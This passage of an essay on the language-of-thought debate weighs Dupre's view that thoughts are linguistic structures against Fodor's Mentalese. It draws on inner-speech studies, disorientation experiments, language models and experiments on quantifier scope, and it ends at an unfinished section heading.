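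The philosopher Saul Kripke gives a harder case, in which someone hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman without realising that they are the same man. Fodor held that Mentalese can have two names here and English has only one. Dupre replies that this person's mental vocabulary has two names that sound alike and, by coincidence, refer to one man. This reply is consistent, but it implies that a mistake about the world can give someone an extra word. The more finely a defender of the identity hypothesis divides words to match thoughts, the more those words resemble the symbols of Mentalese. She can still insist that they belong to the language faculty, but she then needs evidence for this that is independent of her theory.

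### Why pronouns require particular sentences

Extra words cannot solve the problem for "He stole them from her". People can reasonably be supposed to store two words pronounced "sanction", but not a different "he" for every man they might think about. If a thought were a repeatable sentence type, someone who used the sentence to accuse Tom would be thinking the same thing as someone who used it to accuse Harry.

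The hypothesis therefore has to be about tokens, the particular occurrences of words that Dupre identifies with thoughts. "He said he was late", for example, contains two tokens of the word "he". The mind stores "he" once, with a rule for using it, and produces a new token each time it builds a structure containing the word. The token in one structure may stand for Tom and the token in another for Harry. Dupre treats words with several related senses in the same way. "Chicken", for example, means the bird in "feed the chicken lamb" and the meat in "feed the lamb chicken".

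This avoids the objection but creates a difficulty about inference. Suppose a woman thinks "He stole them" and "If he stole them, he should give them back." She can validly infer "He should give them back" only if "he" refers to the same man throughout, and the word doesn't guarantee that. Something in her mind has to track which man each "he" refers to. Linguists often attach numerals to pronouns to show which ones refer to the same person, and if the language faculty supplies something equivalent, a defender of the identity hypothesis can count it as part of the linguistic structure. If memory or attention does the tracking, the inference depends on something outside that structure. Identifying thoughts with tokens does not settle which of these accounts is right.

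### English and Mandarin questions

Languages vary widely, but people generally assume that thoughts do not. A Spaniard who says "Tengo hambre" has the same thought as an English speaker who says "I'm hungry". Otherwise, a translator would have nothing to preserve. If thoughts are the same across languages, they cannot be linguistic structures.

I-languages might vary too, so pointing out that the argument concerns public languages is not enough to answer it. An English speaker asks "What did Harry buy?", with the question word at the front, while a Mandarin speaker asks "Húfēi mǎi-le shénme?", literally "Hufei bought what?". On the traditional generative account, the English speaker's language faculty moves the question word to the front and the Mandarin speaker's does not, so their I-languages build different structures.

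Dupre needs to reply that English and Mandarin questions have the same structure. On this account, the question word occurs twice in both languages, once at the front and once after the verb, like "which book" in Chomsky's example. English speakers pronounce the first occurrence and Mandarin speakers the second. Chomsky and the linguist Cedric Boeckx have proposed extending this approach to grammatical variation in general. If they are right, all humans share the syntax that Dupre's version of the hypothesis relies on.

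Some evidence supports the Mandarin analysis. In English, "Why did she read the book that he wrote?" can be a question about her reasons for reading but not about his reasons for writing. Linguists attribute this to a restriction on moving "why" out of the clause "that he wrote". Mandarin speakers do not appear to move "why", so the restriction should not affect them, but they cannot use the word inside such a clause either. This makes sense if "why" also moves in Mandarin, but inaudibly. The parallel is incomplete, because Mandarin speakers can use "who" and "what" inside these clauses. Dupre calls the analysis "highly controversial" and offers it as the best case for the identity hypothesis without defending it himself.

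Problems with an earlier theory also give the broader proposal some support. Generative linguists used to explain grammatical variation by a set of switches in the language faculty, called parameters, which each child sets to match the language around her. As they studied more languages, they had to posit more and more specific switches, until many concluded that the theory no longer explained much. But its failure does not rule out a better account, and linguists who place some of the variation inside the I-language can still look for one.

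Even the two sentences about hunger are a problem. "Tengo hambre" literally means "I have hunger", with a verb and a noun where English has "am" and an adjective, so the difference isn't just in which words are pronounced. A defender must say either that both speakers build the same structure out of more basic parts or that their thoughts differ slightly after all. Universal syntax is therefore a substantial conjecture, and the argument from variation still applies to anyone who rejects that conjecture but holds that thoughts are the same for everyone.

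### Learning a first language

Fodor's central argument was about how children learn words. He held that a child learns what "llama" means by hypothesizing that people use it for llamas and testing that against what she hears. To form the hypothesis, she must already be able to think about llamas. If she could think only in the language she was learning, she would have to know it before she could learn it. If she thought in a language she had learned earlier, the same problem would arise for that language, and so on without end. Fodor's answer was that she thinks in Mentalese, which nobody learns. Since children do learn English, English and Mentalese must be different languages.

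Fodor called Mentalese innate, meaning only that people do not learn it. He accepted that babies do not think about carburettors and that people acquire the concept after suitable experiences, but he thought this was more like catching a cold than confirming a hypothesis.

Dupre answers that if all human beings share one syntax, it can be innate, just as Mentalese is supposed to be. The child then has to learn only vocabulary and how the people around her externalize syntactic structures. The proposal is attractive because the features that are supposed to vary, such as word order and pronunciation, are largely ones a child can hear, and she doesn't have to learn syntactic structure, which she can't hear.

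This covers grammar if the disputed premise is true, but Fodor's main examples were words. A defender could say that the child's language faculty already has an item meaning "llama" and that she only has to attach a sound to it. But the child would then have a stock of unlearned meanings as large as the one Fodor proposed, and as hard to believe in. Or the defender could deny that learning a concept requires testing hypotheses about it. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey argues that children build new concepts by analogy and induction, though Fodor objected that her account presupposes the concepts it is meant to explain.

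Fodor's argument about words gives Mentalese no advantage, whether or not Carey is right. If she is right, the regress never starts, and the argument gives no reason to believe in Mentalese. If she is wrong, both sides must accept that some concepts are unlearned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly treats the origin of concepts as a problem for anyone who thinks that people have them.

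### If human beings do not share a syntax

If the older generative view is correct, and speakers of English and Mandarin build different structures when they ask what someone bought, a weaker version of the identity hypothesis could still be true. In this version, each person's thoughts are the structures that their own language faculty builds, and those structures differ somewhat between languages. Two people can still believe the same thing using different structures, just as 12 and XII represent the same number.

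This version answers the argument from variation by rejecting the assumption that thoughts are the same in everyone. Dupre notes that this view is widely held but is still an assumption. The success of translation supports it only in part, because it shows that speakers of different languages can share the content of a thought, but not that they share its vehicle. As for learning, a child could begin by thinking with whatever structures her language faculty can build from the start, and her means of thinking would then change as she acquired her language. For this to work, the initial structures must be rich enough to state hypotheses about grammar, or she must learn grammar in some other way.

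If one language's grammar builds a structure that no other language has, the weaker version implies that its speakers may have thoughts that other people cannot have in the same form, which brings the hypothesis closer to Sapir-Whorf. The weaker version also makes bilingual reasoning harder to explain. A bilingual woman may learn from a neighbour, in Mandarin, that the shop is shut, remember being told, in English, that if the shop is shut she should try the market, and set off for the market. If the two grammars build different structures for "the shop is shut", the first thought does not appear inside the second, and a defender of the weaker version has to explain how she combined them. On Fodor's view, she has both thoughts in Mentalese, so the inference is straightforward.

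## The case for thinking in the language one speaks

The bilingual woman might say that she decided to go to the market by thinking it through in Mandarin. Many people would describe their own thinking in the same way. If they are right, the vehicle of such a thought is a sentence of a public language, with its words in order and usually with an imagined sound. On the identity hypothesis, the vehicle is an earlier structure that has no word order or sound.

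Carruthers has defended the claims that people do their conscious propositional thinking in inner speech and that language joins information from mental systems that otherwise work separately. He does not believe the broader claim that people do all their thinking in language. Apes keep track of who has groomed whom and who has fallen out with whom, and he argues that they could not do so without structured thoughts.

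### Inner speech as conscious thinking

People asked what shape the capital letter A encloses will probably picture the letter and find a triangle. To do this, they use the visual system, which normally processes what the eyes take in. Carruthers suggests that thinking can use the language faculty in the same way, by producing imagined sentences.

It is hard to show that these inner sentences do any of the thinking. If a person can think the same thing unconsciously and without words, she may only learn from the inner sentence what she has already thought. Carruthers describes two ways it could do more. First, some inferences are learned operations on symbols, such as long multiplication, which most people can do in their heads only by going through the digits. Second, as the philosopher Keith Frankish proposes, a person can put a new idea into words, decide to accept it, and from then on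 reason and act as if it were true. As long as she remembers her decision, the accepted sentence works much like a belief.

Both accounts are plausible for some thinking. But in Frankish's case, the person must also understand the sentence and judge it worth accepting. If every such judgement required her to accept a further sentence, she could never accept the first. So some of the thinking must happen in another way.

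Inner speech is hard to measure. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gave people headphones that bleeped at random moments during the day and asked them to note what was going through their minds at each bleep. Carruthers reports that everyone without schizophrenia described inner speech at between 7 and 80 per cent of the bleeps, and most described it at more than half. The samples were small, and people who assume that thought must be in words may report words that were not there. In a later study, Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey sampled thirty students and found inner speech in only about a quarter of moments. In about a fifth, the students reported thinking something definite without words or images. If those reports are accurate, people can think consciously in propositions without inner speech. A sceptic could answer that the students inferred afterwards what they must have been thinking.

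Some people report little or no inner speech. *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan, 2024) compared 46 such adults with 47 who reported a great deal of it. Those with little inner speech were worse at remembering words and judging rhymes. They switched between tasks just as well, though psychologists had thought people do this partly by silently instructing themselves. This fits Clark's idea that inner speech is a tool, useful for keeping words in mind. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that conscious propositional thinking takes place in inner speech, because these people must either do very little such thinking or do it in some other form. The identity hypothesis avoids this problem because the linguistic structures it identifies with thought need no sound.

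### The argument from explicitness

Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez-Manrique (2008), in *Thought, Language, and the Argument from Explicitness*, argue that natural language cannot be a vehicle of thought because it is not explicit. A vehicle of thought must itself settle what the thought is about and what would make it true, whereas natural-language sentences depend on the situation for much of this. Fodor used the same gap to argue for Mentalese. Some of his examples no longer show a gap once one looks at a sentence's structure instead of its string of words, but others are harder to explain away.

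Suppose a woman's sister calls from Lisbon and says it is raining there. The woman thinks "It's raining" and leaves her washing on the line. An hour later she sees rain outside her own window, thinks "It's raining" and runs out to bring the washing in. She draws different conclusions from the same inner words, so something other than the words must keep track of which place each thought is about.

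One reply is that the sentence contains a silent element that stands for the place, though linguists dispute whether such an element exists. Someone who thinks that linguistic structures carry thoughts can give this reply, but it does not help anyone who identifies the thought with the words heard in inner speech.

Another reply is that a thought's vehicle need not make everything explicit. A farmer who only ever considers the weather on his own farm can think "It's raining" and act sensibly without representing the place, because he never has to distinguish it from another. This seems right, and it weakens the premise to the claim that a vehicle must make explicit only the differences that affect the thinker's reasoning. But the woman with a sister in Lisbon does reason about two places, so the weaker premise still counts against inner speech being the whole vehicle of her thought. The words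 could still be one part of a vehicle that also has parts outside language.

### Language as a meeting place

In his other proposal, Carruthers assumes that much of the mind consists of modules, each of which handles one kind of information, such as the movements of objects, the layout of a place or what other people want. People can talk about all of these, so the language faculty must receive information from all the modules, and grammar lets it combine words about different subjects. He therefore proposes that the mind uses the language faculty to join different kinds of information. He argues that visual imagery could not do this because vision supplies information to the modules but does not receive their conclusions.

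The structures that do the joining belong to what Chomsky called Logical Form, the level at which the language faculty connects with the rest of the mind. They don't need sound, so this proposal is closer to the identity hypothesis than to the idea that people think in a language such as Mandarin. It differs from the identity hypothesis mainly in holding that thoughts confined to one subject can occur without language.

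Carruthers finds some indirect support in archaeology. According to Steven Mithen, early humans made sophisticated stone tools but did not make different points for different game, or use bone and antler for tools. They may have been unable to combine what they knew about animals with what they knew about tools. But there could be many other reasons they didn't make these things. More direct evidence comes from experiments that disorient people.

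### Finding the keys

In 1986 the psychologist Ken Cheng let rats find food in a rectangular box, took them out, disoriented them and put them back. The rats searched equally often in the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite. These two corners had the same shape, for instance with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right. They differed in brightness and smell, but the rats did not use these cues, which they could use in other tasks. Children under two did the same in a small room with one blue wall, whereas adults went straight to the correct corner.

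Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, asked whether adults do better because they have language. In the first experiment, each of sixteen students stood in a chamber about 1.9 metres long and 1.2 metres wide and watched an experimenter hide some keys in a corner. The student then turned round at least ten times with eyes closed before opening them and pointing to where the keys were. When all the walls were white, the students divided their choices between the two matching corners. When one short wall was blue, they usually chose correctly. But in their first four trials, which also had a blue wall, they had to repeat a recording of newspaper articles as they listened to it, and they chose mainly between the matching corners, as if the blue wall were not there.

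The researchers then tested whether any demanding task would have this effect. Sixteen other students clapped along to a constantly changing rhythm instead of repeating speech. They did worse than when they had nothing else to do, but still chose the right corner far more often than the opposite one. Separately, people searched for a letter on a screen while following either the speech or the rhythm. The rhythm seemed at least as distracting, whether they tapped it out or repeated the syllable "na" in time with it. People could also still remember the wall's colour while repeating speech. Twelve more people, repeating speech throughout, saw an experimenter hide a sticker directly behind either the blue wall or a white one, and they reliably remembered which.

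Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues concluded that people need language to combine shape with colour. They also cite work with children aged five to seven, whose success depended on whether they used phrases such as "left of the orange one" rather than on their age, vocabulary or non-verbal intelligence.

The result is less useful to Carruthers because of how the students repeated the recording. They had learned to do so word by word, or even syllable by syllable, without waiting for whole phrases. This occupied their speech, but it is less clear how far it occupied the part of the mind that builds sentence structures, which is the part his proposal concerns.

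### Later attempts to repeat the result

Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, suspected that vague instructions had caused much of the original students' difficulty. Those students knew only that they would see something happen and should try to notice it. Nineteen students given the same instructions found the keys on about 2.7 of four trials while repeating speech. Someone relying on shape alone would average two, so the speech interfered with their use of the blue wall but did not stop it. Another nineteen knew that they would have to find a hidden object and had one practice trial. This group succeeded on about 3.5 of four trials while repeating speech, and did not do significantly better when silent.

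Ratliff and Newcombe also gave sixteen students a spatial task, picturing a block letter and classifying each of its corners. The students' score fell to about 2.1. They answered "yes" or "no" aloud, so the task used some language, but answering this way is far less demanding than repeating an article. A shortage of spatial attention would explain the result better than a shortage of language.

If sentence structure joins the colour to the shape, repeating meaningful prose should impair performance more than repeating nonsense. Bek, Blades and colleagues (2009) compared the two in *Linguistic Processes in Visuospatial Representation*. Their participants scored well above chance in both cases and, if anything, slightly worse with the nonsense syllables. Bek and colleagues add that repeating prose had weak or statistically insignificant effects in Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues' *Spatial reorientation*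 and in *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?* (2008). *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation* found disruption only when the instructions were unclear and there were visual distractions.

Creatures without language can also do the task. Ratliff and Newcombe cite successes by chickens, pigeons, monkeys and fish, and by children of 17 to 24 months when the room had four times the floor area. Carruthers answers that an animal need not combine colour and shape in one thought, because it could first find its bearings from the coloured wall and then use shape to choose a corner. This may well be true, but adults could do the same. If they do, their success is no evidence that they combine the two kinds of information, and language is not needed to explain it. Carruthers also suggests that larger rooms help children because they have more time and reason to think, and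 that those who succeed are only just able to put the relevant phrase together. That might be true of four-year-olds, but it is hardly true of children of 17 months.

Carruthers had abandoned the argument by 2012, as Duval (2024) points out in *In defense of language-independent flexibility*. Duval also argues that neuroscientific evidence on reorientation in rodents and humans favours the view that modules connect without language.

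Research on numbers gives better support to the idea that people think in a particular public language. Carruthers describes experiments in which Elizabeth Spelke and Sanna Tsivkin taught new arithmetic and facts to students who spoke Russian and English. The students recalled exact numbers more easily in the language they had learned them in. This was not true of approximate numbers or facts without numbers, so the effect was not just that a memory is easier to retrieve in its original language. People seem to use the number words of a particular language when they think about large exact numbers. This role for language is significant, but much narrower than joining information on every subject.

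### Public symbols in a mind without any

A more radical view is that the mind has no sentence-like representations until it learns a public language. The brain might be a network that is good at recognising patterns, as Churchland supposes, and learning English would give it words and sentences to recognise and rearrange. Daniel Dennett held a view of this kind, and Clark has developed a related one. This view would explain how people can reason in orderly steps without being born with Mentalese.

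Dupre criticises this idea, and his ambiguous sentence about the keys in the basket shows the difficulty. Its sounds and letters don't determine which phrases belong together, so the listener has to supply the grouping. A mind that could represent only the string of words could not grasp either meaning. If it can represent the grouping, it already has structured representations of its own. Public words may have helped it develop them, but it then reasons with more than a copy of those words.

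This objection does not rule out a network that starts without such representations and learns them from sentences. Language models appear to have done something like this, and some philosophers and psychologists now use them as evidence about human thought.

### What language models add

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, treats the development of AI as an enormous, unplanned experiment on what language does for a mind. He argues that language models do domain-general reasoning, which means drawing sensible conclusions about many different subjects, such as physics, numbers and people's motives, and combining them in a single inference. He also argues that AI systems without extensive training on language do not reason this way, and he explains the difference by proposing that language compresses the world.

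Rothschild argues that language makes general reasoning manageable because it is both compact and able to describe almost anything. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits on a computer, while a 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a modest video call, takes about 12 million. The video also shows the thief's coat and how he broke the lock, but most of that detail makes no difference to what the owner should do next. A system that predicts the next frame has to deal with all of it, whereas one that predicts the next word chooses from far fewer possibilities. Chess notation is also compact, but it can describe only chess.

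Steven Pinker once argued against the idea that people think in natural language. He said that speakers have to compress their thoughts because speech is slow, but that the brain has no such need because its parts can exchange huge amounts of information. Rothschild replies that leaving out irrelevant detail also makes inference easier. This is true regardless of why language evolved.

The negative half of his claim is easier to refute. Rothschild says it would be false if a system trained without language could continue videos in ways that required strong reasoning about causes, people and numbers, or could learn new games as quickly as people do. A system that learned partly from text would not be a counterexample, even if its videos were realistic, so he sets aside OpenAI's video generator Sora because it relies on a language model. Language models that learn to play new games don't count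 either, for the same reason.

A world model, a network that learns to predict how its surroundings will change, is a better test if it learns from video alone. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video without text. After further training on about 62 hours of robot video, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. A network can therefore learn a useful amount about physical causes without language. This does not refute Rothschild, because moving objects on a table does not require reasoning about motives or numbers. But he wrote in mid-2025 and drew many of his examples from 2024 or earlier. His claim about what no existing system can do is safest read as a description of AI up to the time he wrote, and it needs checking against each new generation of video and world models.

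Even if the claim is true, compression may not be the whole explanation. Text contains conclusions people have already reached about physics, law and one another, while video mostly shows what happened. A network trained on text therefore gets both a compact format and a great deal of knowledge, and Rothschild accepts that language models cannot learn either without the other.

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, put more weight on what the vocabulary already contains. Almost everyone can learn a system of number words that hardly anyone could invent, and the same is true of thousands of other useful distinctions that earlier generations worked out. They cite experiments in which people with otherwise identical experience learned categories more easily when the categories had names. Lupyan and colleagues also suggest that the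 best test of language's importance for AI would be to compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other material. They predict that networks trained without language could match the intelligence of animals but would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds.

These arguments make a strong case that language is useful to a mind that has to learn about many subjects. They also weaken Fodor's argument that a child could not learn a first language without already having one to think in. A language model starts with no such language and learns to use English by gradual adjustment, so not every learner faces the regress Fodor described. Rothschild emphasises that this shows what is possible, not what children do. Language models learn from far more words than any child hears, and children can already tell objects, people and causes apart before they can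 talk.

These advantages do not establish what thoughts are made of. A sentence of Mentalese or a structure in an I-language could leave out the thief's coat just as an English sentence does, so compression is no reason to prefer one of these vehicles over another. The advantages of an inherited vocabulary do come from public language, but a person could learn the concept of seventeen from the word "seventeen" and then think about seventeen in some other form. Lupyan and colleagues themselves say that the effects of language on thinking and perceiving do not imply that either takes place in language.

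## Sentences people understand although the grammar cannot build them

Dupre answers the traditional arguments for a separate language of thought, but then raises a new objection to the identity hypothesis. People understand some sentences that the language faculty apparently cannot build. Understanding a sentence means grasping the thought it expresses, so people seem to have thoughts for which the language faculty has no structure. If so, some thoughts are not linguistic structures, and the hypothesis is false.

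The objection relies on the difference between grammatical and acceptable sentences. A sentence is grammatical if the language faculty can build it, and acceptable if native speakers find it natural. "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught squeaked" follows ordinary rules but baffles most people, because they have to keep three unfinished clauses in mind at once. Linguists have always recognised cases like this. Dupre points out that if memory and attention can make a grammatical sentence unacceptable, something outside the grammar might make an ungrammatical sentence acceptable. For his purposes, the sentence need not sound natural, as long as people understand it.

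### Why newer theories produce more of these sentences

Early generative linguists seldom had to call an acceptable sentence ungrammatical, because they could add a rule whenever they met a sentence their rules didn't cover. Linguists who follow Chomsky's Minimalist Program, which aims to explain grammar with as few operations as possible, have much less freedom to add rules. When a sentence doesn't fit, they often prefer to keep the grammar simple and explain the sentence by something outside the grammar. Many of them now treat even word order, once a central topic of syntax, as part of externalization, the process that turns sentence structure into speech or sign.

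Sentences that people understand but the grammar cannot generate are awkward for defenders of the identity hypothesis. To explain how English and Mandarin speakers can have the same thoughts, they need the simple, universal grammar that Minimalists propose. But a grammar that covers less will more often fail to generate sentences people understand.

It also means that each counterexample is only as secure as the judgement that the sentence is ungrammatical. That judgement can be hard to make even for an ordinary sentence such as "That book, Marta loves". Perhaps the grammar moves "that book" to the front, or perhaps the grammar does not allow this and speakers pronounce it there for emphasis, in which case the sentence is ungrammatical even though it sounds normal.

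### From "They is happy" to "sneezed his tooth"

Hesitations are easy to explain. No grammar generates the "umm" in "I... umm, went to the, uh, to the shop", but the speaker's thought doesn't contain an "umm" either. She formed an ordinary structure and hesitated while pronouncing it.

In "They is happy" and "Him told me the time", the structure itself seems wrong. Dupre suggests that listeners repair such sentences, turning "They is happy" into "They are happy", and understand the result. He cites research by Arregui and colleagues, who found that people judge a sentence less acceptable the more repair it needs. If listeners do repair these sentences, then the language faculty does produce the thought they end up with.

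"Ivan sneezed his tooth across the table", an example from the linguist Adele Goldberg, is a harder case. "Sneeze" normally takes no object, which is why "Ivan sneezed Siobhan" makes no sense, yet everyone understands what happened to the tooth. "Siobhan danced the night away" has the same feature and sounds normal. Goldberg and other construction grammarians hold that people learn whole sentence patterns by analogy and can then use them with new verbs. Dupre compares this to learning a formal logic, which people do with general powers of memory and inference. If such learning gives people thoughts that their grammar could not supply, thought goes beyond the language faculty.

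But Dupre adds that students may learn logic by translating its formulas into their own language, in which case the formulas give them no new thoughts. The ungrammatical sentence about Ivan's tooth may also express no new thought, since "Ivan sneezed, and this sent his tooth across the table" is grammatical and describes the same event.

### A teacher who speaks every language

The example that Dupre finds hardest to explain away is "This is the department which employs a teacher who speaks every language". He hears two readings:

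- **One teacher:** there is a teacher *t* in the department such that, for every language *l*, *t* speaks *l*.
- **Many teachers:** for every language *l*, there is a teacher *t* in the department such that *t* speaks *l*.

The one-teacher reading requires a single person who speaks an extraordinary number of languages, while the many-teachers reading requires only a large department whose members speak different ones, so that one might speak Welsh and another Tamil.

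Linguists call this a difference in scope. On a standard account, which goes back to the linguist Robert May, phrases such as "a teacher" and "every language" can move upwards in a sentence's structure without any audible effect, and the higher phrase takes wider scope. "A drone surveilled every building" can mean that each building had its own drone because "every building" can move above "a drone". For the many-teachers reading, "every language" has to move out of the relative clause "who speaks every language" to a position above "a teacher".

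The difficulty is that phrases do not seem able to leave relative clauses. In 1967 John Ross called such clauses "islands", and his constraint explains why English speakers reject this question:

*Which language did the department employ a teacher who speaks?

A later explanation is that phrases move in short steps, each crossing at most one boundary (the edge of a clause or noun phrase). In "What did Rahim claim that he read?", the word "what" first moves to the front of "that he read" and then to the front of the sentence. In the question about the department, "who" already occupies the stopping place at the front of the relative clause, so "which language" would have to cross two boundaries in one step to leave both the clause and the noun phrase "a teacher who speaks". If inaudible movement follows the same rule, "every language" cannot get out either, and the grammar cannot build the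 many-teachers reading.

Dupre concludes that we can think a thought that our language cannot represent. This is too strong, because "For every language, the department employs a teacher who speaks it" is grammatical and has the required meaning, so the language faculty can supply the thought. We still need to explain how a listener reaches it from a different sentence that should allow only the one-teacher reading.

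### Unusual pronunciation

One possible explanation is that these sentences are odd ways to pronounce structures the grammar can build. On this account, "Siobhan danced the night away" has the same underlying structure as "Siobhan danced until the night was over", and English speakers have learned a special way to pronounce it. The sentence about Ivan would also contain a silent element meaning "cause".

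Other languages provide some support. Japanese speakers change the verb *agaru*, "go up", to *ageru*, "raise", and so mark audibly the causation that, on this account, English speakers leave silent. Dupre also cites work by Papafragou and colleagues, who found that people remember motion equally well even when their languages describe it differently. We would expect this if the languages differed only in externalization, but a believer in Mentalese would expect it too.

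The trouble is that the same rule should apply to sentences that English speakers reject:

- *Siobhan danced the Tango the night away.
- *Siobhan danced happily the night away.
- *Ivan sneezed violently his tooth across the table.

"Siobhan danced the Tango until the night was over" is a good sentence. If speakers may pronounce "until the night was over" as "the night away", they should also be able to say "Siobhan danced the Tango the night away", which is a bad sentence. Dupre calls this the overgeneration problem, because a rule loose enough to allow the good sentences also allows bad ones.

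### Repair

If the sentences are ungrammatical, listeners might instead repair them, as they do with "They is happy". Dupre describes one way this could work. The listener recognises a familiar pattern, "Ivan [verb] his tooth across the table", which fits "pushed". She then puts "sneezed" in the gap and gives it a meaning that suits the pattern. Overgeneration is a problem for this proposal too, because it does not explain why she cannot put "danced the Tango" in the gap in "Siobhan [verb] the night away".

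The natural answer is that the gap is for a verb, and "danced the Tango" is a verb with its object. Dupre considers this answer and replies that the restriction itself needs explaining. He is right if listeners repair sentences just by guessing intelligently what the speaker meant, since anyone can guess what the Tango sentence means. But if they repair sentences by fitting them to grammatical patterns, we should expect a restriction to verbs. The examples with adverbs are even weaker evidence of overgeneration. "*Ivan pushed violently his tooth across the table" is just as bad, because English speakers do not normally put an adverb between a verb and its object. Moving the adverb solves the problem, as in "Siobhan happily danced the night away".

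A defender of the identity hypothesis also has less to explain than the overgeneration problem suggests. The hypothesis is about which thoughts people can have, and people do understand the Tango sentence. People can repair that sentence and still find that it sounds bad, as they do with "They is happy". But repair does not explain why "Siobhan danced the night away" sounds so good.

Scope is a more serious test because repair could produce meanings that listeners do not get. Dupre argues that if repair lets "every language" take scope outside its relative clause, it should also give "It was a man who told me that every philosopher loves Frege" a second reading, in which a different man could have told me about each philosopher. Dupre cannot get this reading, though the situation it describes is easy to imagine.

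If researchers found that listeners always have to repair ungrammatical sentences before understanding them, the identity hypothesis would explain why. If thoughts are grammatical structures, nobody can grasp a thought without building one. Someone with a separate Mentalese might be expected to go straight from the words to a Mentalese sentence at least occasionally. Dupre thinks a finding of universal repair would be strong evidence for the hypothesis. It would be evidence, but a follower of Fodor could reply that listeners translate into Mentalese from grammatical structures, not from strings of words, so they would also have to repair the structure first. The opposite finding would be more decisive, because a person who clearly understood a sentence without building any grammatical structure for it would be a counterexample, unless one denied that this kind of understanding was thought.

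### More entries in the mental dictionary

In a footnote, Dupre mentions a simpler way to deal with the verbs. "Ivan sneezed his tooth across the table" is ungrammatical only if a speaker's lexicon, her mental store of words, lists "sneeze" solely as a verb without an object. The lexicon might have another entry for "sneeze" that allows a thing that moves and the path it takes, or speakers might create such an entry when they need it. The sentence would then be grammatical and need no repair.

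This reply also helps with overgeneration. "Ivan sneezed Siobhan" includes no path, so it does not fit the new entry. An entry for "dance" whose object is a stretch of time cannot also take "the Tango" as an object. The identity hypothesis can accept such entries, since Dupre's version already treats vocabulary as learned.

Adding entries this way would be repetitive, because people can also cough a crumb across a table or laugh an actor off the stage, and the lexicon would need much the same extra entry for each such verb. Construction grammarians can fairly say it is simpler to suppose that people have learned a single pattern. A Minimalist has trouble accepting such a pattern, because in her theory grammatical structure comes only from merging words and does not exist before the words are in place. But she could treat the pattern as a silent word meaning roughly "cause to go", which Merge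 combines with the verb. Speakers would then have learned one new word, and the language faculty could build the sentence in the usual way. The examples with verbs are therefore not a strong objection. But a richer lexicon does not explain the many-teachers reading, which involves ordinary words in their ordinary senses.

### Faulty structures and impossible ones

The language faculty might also build some structures that it marks as faulty. Dupre illustrates this with "*It seems the child to be sleeping". In Chomsky's theory from around 1980, the grammar must first build something like "seems the child to be sleeping" to produce "The child seems to be sleeping". At that stage "the child" lacks Case, the property that distinguishes "he" from "him" and that every pronounced noun phrase needs. "To be sleeping" cannot assign Case, so "the child" moves up to "seems", which can. If it doesn't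 move, the structure is complete but faulty. People could then understand the faulty sentence because the language faculty has built a structure that expresses the thought.

This idea is difficult to fit into current theory. Minimalists say that structures with such faults are "uninterpretable" by the systems that deal with meaning. Taken literally, this would mean that they cannot be thoughts. Dupre proposes a weaker sense of the word, in which such a structure has a meaning but is defective. However, some linguists argue that the language faculty never builds faulty structures, which would rule out this defence.

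Reasoning raises another difficulty. Suppose a father hears "It seems the child to be sleeping" and already believes that if the child seems to be sleeping, he should turn the radio down. He will turn it down. But the faulty structure does not match the first half of his belief, and inference as Dupre understands it requires such a match. The father therefore seems to need the correct structure as well. If he gets it by repairing the sentence, that would be enough to explain his inference without the faulty structure.

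In any case, the defence cannot save the many-teachers reading. Structures that break the rule about boundaries are supposed to be impossible to build, not just faulty. Minimalists justify the rule by the effort it saves. If phrases move only in short steps, the language faculty can discard the lower parts of a structure while building the rest. The rule would save no effort if the faculty built structures with long steps and rejected them afterwards. The identity hypothesis thus predicts that people will find no meaning in a sentence whose only possible structure breaks the rule. Dupre finds some support for this in "*What did Rahim believe the claim that he read?", which he says people typically cannot interpret. That is doubtful, since someone who knows that Rahim believed the claim that he read *Middlemarch* could probably answer the question. A listener could be repairing the sentence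 in order to answer, but then it contrasts less sharply with merely faulty sentences than Dupre supposes.

### Experiments on the second reading

Dupre relies on his own judgment and informal polling for the many-teachers reading, and he concedes that it is somewhat unnatural. If hardly anyone else could understand the sentence that way, the objection would lose its best example. Philipp (2022), in *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities in English, German, and Asante Twi (Akan)*, tested similar sentences under controlled conditions.

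In one experiment, American participants read that a police officer hoped new surveillance cameras might record the burglars. Some then read that "a newly installed surveillance camera recorded every burglar", while others read that "there was a newly installed surveillance camera that recorded every burglar", which puts "every burglar" inside a relative clause. Philipp asked whether the sentence could mean that more than one camera had recorded the burglars. The 43 people in the analysis said yes 52 per cent of the time, with or without the relative clause. They got only about 10 per cent of the control questions wrong, but Philipp had already excluded 15 people for getting too many wrong.

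People probably did not say yes merely because one camera does not rule out others. When a control sentence described a folder positioned so that it covered a letter, only 6 per cent of answers allowed that more than one folder had covered it. Philipp also made a new group choose between the two readings. They chose the one with several cameras 39 per cent of the time without the relative clause and 32 per cent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

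"There was" may make the reading easier to get, and Dupre's sentence does not use it to introduce the teacher. A follow-up experiment with 42 people included sentences closer to Dupre's, such as "the commander launched an unmanned drone that surveilled every suspicious building". Participants accepted the reading with several drones for 37 per cent of such sentences, compared with 48 per cent for sentences without a relative clause. Relative clauses reduced acceptance more among German speakers. In *Empirical investigations on quantifier scope ambiguities in German*, Philipp and Zimmermann (2020) tested 67 of them with sentences like the one about the cameras, and adding a relative clause reduced acceptance from 39 per cent to 21 per cent.

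The reading is therefore real, at least for many English speakers, and less marginal than Dupre feared. But the results cast doubt on his assumption that the grammar cannot produce it. If a relative clause prevented the grammar from building the reading, listeners would have to reach it indirectly and would presumably accept it much less often. But in the English sentences with "there was", the relative clause made no measurable difference.

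### Whether the grammar forbids it

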